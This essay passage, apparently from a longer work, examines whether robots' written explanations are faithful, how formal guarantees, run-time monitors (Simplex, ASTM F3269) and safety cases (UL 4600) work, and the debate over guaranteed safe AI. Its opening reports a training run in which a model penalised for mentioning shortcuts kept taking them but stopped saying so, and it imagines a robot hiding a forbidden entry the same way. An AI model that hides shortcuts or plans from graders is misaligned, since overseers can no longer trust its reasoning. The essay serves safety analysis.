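Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46 while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer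 see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model less likely to mention them.

The run was small, did not involve a robot and did not contribute to any released model, but the same mechanism could apply to a robot. If engineers penalized the inspection robot's model for writing "I will enter although a forklift is there", training could teach it to stop writing the sentence but still enter. Penalizing the forbidden entry itself would avoid this particular incentive to hide the plan.

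### "It explains itself, so it is under control"

People rarely state this argument in full. To reach its conclusion, it needs at least these premises:

1. The robot gives a reason for each action.
2. The reason is true of its surroundings.
3. The reason produced the action.
4. The link between reasons and actions will hold in new situations and after further training.
5. Somebody can read the reason in time to intervene.
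6. Rejecting or correcting the reason changes the action.

Developers can satisfy the first premise by design, and a person with a clear view of the bay can check the second. The driving studies mostly concern the third. Their results vary by model, but no study shows that a reason influenced the system's action just because the system stated it fluently.

The Gemini result is a reason for caution about the fourth premise, because training changed what the model disclosed. The link between a system's explanation and its actions can also vary between tasks. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examines a robot arm that writes its reasoning before each group of movements. Across forty simulated tasks, corrupting that reasoning hurt performance mainly in one set of ten. An engineer who tested only those ten would overestimate how much the arm relies on its written reasoning in other tasks.

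Time is a problem for the fifth premise. Nvidia's model needed 99 milliseconds to process the images, write 40 tokens and plan a trajectory. A passenger would need several seconds to read the text, and the car could produce dozens more texts in that time.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* points out that an operator can always rewrite the robot's reasoning, but this corrects the robot only if its later actions depend on the text. With AutoVLA, replacing the stated decision would often have had little effect on its actions. A stop button that bypasses the model does not have this weakness.

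Even if all six premises were true, the robot could still break its rules. It might enter beside a forklift while displaying "Entering because the inspection is overdue". That explanation could be faithful, giving the robot's actual reason, but the manager would still need a shield to keep the robot out.

### Finding faults, contesting decisions and investigating accidents

An explanation can help engineers find faults even if it isn't faithful. Before further training, Nvidia's model described a construction site as ordinary driving and left out the barriers. That omission gave engineers a reason to look for a problem in perception or text generation. Rodríguez and Sánchez similarly used SafeTap's generated explanations to help find that most violations came from excessive speed, an unsuitable gait or a failure to recover after instability.

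*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes software monitors that compare the text from the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 with its trajectory while the system runs, and provides 150 annotated pairs for testing them. The annotators judged whether the text was reliable without using the trajectory, so that a wrong description of the road isn't confused with a path that doesn't match the description. A mismatch is a reason for concern, though it doesn't show whether the text or the path is wrong. A match is weak evidence of safety because both may contain the same mistake.

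A robot's written plan can also be compared with what happened after it acted. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. If the inspection robot writes that it will photograph the gauge but returns with a picture of a wall, the result is wrong even though the plan may have guided every movement.

A stated reason also gives people something specific to contest. If the robot reports a forklift in an empty bay, a worker can point out the error, and an engineer can check the label. When the task is impossible, the synthesis explanations described earlier let the user dispute a particular rule. The manager should be able to see the rule log as well as the generated sentence. Otherwise, she may argue with a reason that had no effect on the decision.

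After an accident, the generated text can suggest what to examine, but investigators need recorded data to test it. For a driving model, this includes the images, motion data, text, model version and random seed. *VLADriveBench* reports that Alpamayo produced the same trajectory when researchers put its own text back into the model with the same seed. Investigators could first reproduce the decision this way, preferably on the same type of processor, and then change one input at a time. If the text mentions a pedestrian but erasing the pedestrian changes nothing, they should also try erasing the other objects that could have stopped the car, since one of them may be the actual cause.

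## What a guarantee claims and what certifiers accept

Suppose a supplier tells the warehouse manager that the inspection robot is "formally verified" never to enter the bay while a forklift is in it. Written out in full, that claim is a conditional. If

1. the formula expresses what the manager meant,
2. the labels match what is happening in the bay,
3. the model covers everything that the robot and its surroundings can really do, and
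4. the checker and the code on the robot are sound,

then the robot will obey the rule she had in mind. Premises 2 to 4 are enough to conclude that the robot's behaviour satisfies the formula. Premise 1 connects the formula to what she wants.

### What supports each premise

**Intent** rests mainly on judgment. A translator's benchmark score measures how well it handled other people's orders, and the manager's verdicts on example runs are only as good as her reading of them. Proofs can establish part of the match. FRET's developers, for example, proved that their formulas match the defined meaning of a FRETISH sentence, but no proof can show that the manager chose the right sentence.

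The evidence that the camera labels objects correctly is statistical: a miss rate from test images, a confidence interval, and the assumption that the bay will keep looking like those images. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a forklift. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that engineers can sometimes define safety precisely for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct object detection. In the warehouse, "the robot and a forklift are never in the bay together" is a precise statement about positions. Engineers can hold the whole robot to that standard, but they still have to measure how often the camera is wrong.

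**The model** rests on a mixture of proof, measurement and assumption. Software can prove that a grid includes every movement allowed by the robot's equations of motion. But the braking distance in those equations comes from measurements, and the assumption that forklift drivers stop at the threshold may be only someone's opinion. Models can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. Forklift drivers who learn that the robot always gives way could do the same.

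The checker and the code come closest to having a proof. A program that checks finished proofs can be a few hundred lines long, short enough for people to review. The operating-system kernel seL4, with about 8,700 lines of C, has a machine-checked proof that its code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. But the proof holds only if the hardware works as expected. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

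### Adding up the errors

Here is a toy calculation with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the formula is wrong for the manager's order, a 1% chance of a harmful labelling error during one run, and a 0.5% chance that something happens in that run that the model does not cover. The proof itself is perfect. The *union bound* states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

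P(failure) ≤ 3% + 1% + 0.5% = 4.5%

The bound holds even if the errors are related. The chance that at least one occurs is 4.45% if they are independent and 3% if they overlap as much as possible. The robot may fail less often than these errors occur, because a wrong formula does not always lead to wrong behaviour. For instance, the entry ban and the presence ban give the same verdict on runs A and B.

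A better proof would not lower the 4.5% bound, because none of the 4.5% comes from the proof. If the engineers had started with a handwritten proof with a 0.1% chance of a mistake, switching to a machine-checked one would have lowered the bound from 4.6% to 4.5%. Halving the translation error would lower it from 4.5% to 3%.

The result also depends on the number of runs. Over 100 runs with the same formula, the translation error counts once but the other two count 100 times, so the bound is 3% + 100 × 1.5% = 153%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 78%. A translation error affects either all the runs or none of them, so there is a 3% chance that the robot follows the wrong rule in all 100.

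Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for model error. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the behaviour satisfies the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and the system takes one step per second, this lower bound falls to 37% after 10,000 steps, or less than three hours. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

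### Assurance cases

Engineers combine proofs, statistics and judgments in an *assurance case*, or *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

For the inspection robot, the main claim might be that it enters an occupied bay less than once in ten years. A claim for each of the four premises would support the main claim. The evidence for these supporting claims would be the manager's answers about example runs, the detector's test results, braking measurements on a wet floor, and the model checker's output. Writing the case out exposes gaps. For example, if nobody has counted how often drivers stop at the threshold, the claim about drivers has no evidence to support it.

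The case also has to state how strong each piece of evidence is. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, so it probably fails less than once in a million miles. We can be only about 63% confident in that conclusion, and it holds only for roads like those where the car drove.

### Simplex: a simple controller that takes over

The *Simplex* pattern reduces how much engineers have to verify. A complex controller, such as one run by a language model, drives the machine most of the time. A simple, verified controller takes over before the complex one can cause a violation.

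*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a version called black-box Simplex. At each step, the software checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety if the complex controller acted for a little longer. This check does not require knowing how the complex controller works.

Suppose a forklift is in the bay and the robot is moving at 2 m/s towards the line where it has to stop. On a wet floor it needs 4 metres to brake, and the software checks ten times a second, so the robot moves 0.2 metres between checks. At 4.3 metres from the line, one more step would leave 4.1 metres, so the language model stays in control. At 4.1 metres, one more step would leave only 3.9 metres, so the simple controller takes over and brakes.

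The engineers can then replace the language model without repeating the proof about braking. They still depend on the forklift label and the braking distance being correct. The simple controller also needs a safe option wherever the complex controller is allowed to go, including beside the pump.

### ASTM F3269: run-time assurance for aircraft

The standards organization ASTM has turned this pattern into a practice for aviation, written mainly for drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, applies to any "complex function" that its developers did not build to accepted aviation standards, including machine-learning software. Four components surround it:

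- an *input manager*, which checks incoming data for consistency
- a *safety monitor*, which watches the complex function, the aircraft or both
- a *switch*, which determines whose commands reach the aircraft
- one or more *recovery functions*, which keep the aircraft in a safe state

These four have to be "assured", meaning backed by enough evidence of rigorous development. A safety assessment of the aircraft determines how much evidence is enough. Designers set bounds that the aircraft must never cross, and an earlier threshold at which the monitor hands control to a recovery function. The protection covers only situations that both the monitor and a recovery function can handle.

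ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active and still includes it in what seems to be its 2026 volume of aircraft standards. Developers derive requirements from the standard, add them to the aircraft's specification, and then verify and validate them, but following the standard does not in itself certify an aircraft.

A language interface changes little if it only tells the complex function where to fly. If the language model misinterprets "survey the north field", the drone will still stay within its bounds. The interface matters much more if the operator's words are supposed to change the bounds, as in "stay away from the school today". Under ASTM's definitions, designers determine the bounds during design, although the bounds can be dynamic, and assured components may not rely directly on unassured data. A formula from an unverified translator would therefore need an assured check before the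 monitor could enforce it. Without that check, the drone would avoid the school only as reliably as the complex function works.

### UL 4600: judging the argument

UL 4600 applies to autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It sets out what a safety case has to cover, not a test that the product must pass, and the developer chooses the technology and the evidence. "We're not standardizing the product", Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

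Specialists in the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case. An assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The developer does not have to publish the case, so a buyer may learn that a robot conforms to the standard without seeing the evidence about forklifts.

The third edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, was the latest listed in late 2026, and engineers were still using it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (April 2026) combines it with ISO 5083, a newer standard for automated driving.

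A product that takes orders in words needs a longer safety case. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams should add whatever else is relevant to their product. For the inspection robot, that would include evidence about misheard orders, ambiguous orders, changes to the language model, and orders from workers who lack the authority to give them. A proof that the robot obeys the formula produced from an order would support one branch of the safety argument, but these other branches would still need evidence.

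### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is law rather than a voluntary standard. It sets health and safety requirements that machines must meet before manufacturers can sell them or put them into service, and it covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity. It applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive remains in force until then.

A machine with AI could also have fallen under the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves these requirements into the machinery rules. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI that give protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adds them, manufacturers cannot know exactly what they will have to show. EUROGIP, a French organization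 that follows workplace risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on the details and that harmonized standards on AI for machinery are not available yet. The general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

It matters a lot whether a language interface is a *safety component*. The amended definition includes any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any component whose failure endangers them. An interface sold purely for convenience has no safety purpose, but it could still meet the second part if a mistranslated order could send the robot into a forklift's path. The manufacturer would have a stronger case that the interface is not a safety component if a separate, reliable shield kept the robot out of that path whatever commands the interface produced. The shield would itself be a safety component, and so, probably,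 would the software of any AI camera it relied on to detect forklifts.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of highly capable or safety-critical AI to provide much stronger evidence of safety than they do now. Under their proposal, a *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

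They argue that testing alone cannot rule out undiscovered failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

The proposal ranks each component by how much safety it would provide. The scale for specifications runs from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want. An English rule interpreted by a black-box AI system is at level 2. LEASH, whose learned gates interpret 13 English rules, would probably be at that level. A logical formula whose terms depend on neural networks, such as the forklift ban with a camera detector, is at level 4. The scale for verifiers runs to level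 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Testing and automated searches for failures rank lower unless there is a known limit on what they have missed.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson argues in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that many of the relevant systems are far too complex to verify formally. He suggests that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies for years.

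Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. For a virus, Ammann proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

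The warehouse has the same trade-off. A model in which a forklift may arrive at any moment is a sound overapproximation of the drivers' behavior, and it requires no theory of how they think. But in that model, the presence ban keeps the robot out of the bay permanently. A commenter on Ammann's article, who had attended the workshop that produced the 2024 paper, calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be both feasible and useful. This dismissal is too sweeping for a warehouse, where engineers can install an interlock to make the environment fit a simpler model. It is more convincing for a robot on a public street, where nobody can put a gate in front of every pedestrian.

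Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some assumptions are stronger than others. A physical test of the robot includes the wet floor and the pallets whether or not anyone thought to model them. The engineers have to assume that future days will be like the test days, which may be easier to defend than the assumption that their model includes everything that can happen in the bay.

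Their other reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so a good enough model must be possible. That may hold for deliberate plans, but it doesn't cover accidents, since a robot can hit a forklift because it lacked an accurate model of the bay.

The two sides agree more about where the method fits. Ammann thinks it works best in areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids, and is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. By that standard, the method could reasonably be applied to the robot's movements near the bay, but not to the conversation that produces its orders.

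They also disagree about the word "guarantee". The same critic supports monitoring systems while they run, but argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee. If the proof assumes that the robot can brake at 0.5 m/s², it makes sense to monitor the braking and switch to a slower mode when the floor doesn't allow that much. Still, the critic has a point about how buyers will understand the word. Another commenter, who works on the approach, calls "guaranteed safe" a misnomer for one imperfect layer of protection among several.

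### When proofs become cheap

For a long time, the effort required for proofs limited what engineers could verify. In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, which discusses a 2013 paper, Fisher recommends keeping the verified decision-maker as small as possible, because verifying a very large one would probably be infeasible.

By 2026, language models were doing much of this work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a toolkit for building software agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that expertise is still needed, but they give concrete examples of why the difficulty has moved to specifications and models.

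Etcd is a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, it produced more or less the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications written by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the code.

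A specification can also make a false statement provable. Researchers gave one translation model a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model's formal version required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true and the statement holds trivially. Contradictory assumptions about forklifts would have the same effect, since every controller would then satisfy the specification. The engineers can test for this by running the checker on an absurd claim, such as that the robot never leaves its dock. If the checker proves the claim, the assumptions or the system model are wrong.

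Tolmach and Klaus recommend deriving the model from the code with a fixed translation program. Engineers can verify that program, or at least fix an error in it once for all future uses. A check that takes less work is to run the model and the real program on the same inputs and look for differences. Both methods help show that the model matches the code, but neither shows that the rule is the one the manager wants.

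Producing proofs faster does not change the 4.5% in the toy calculation. That figure could rise if a language model writes the formula and the model of the warehouse as well as the proof, and nobody reviews them. Engineers would do well to spend the time they save on proofs with people who know the work, such as the expert who helped to clarify the dressing robot's requirements.
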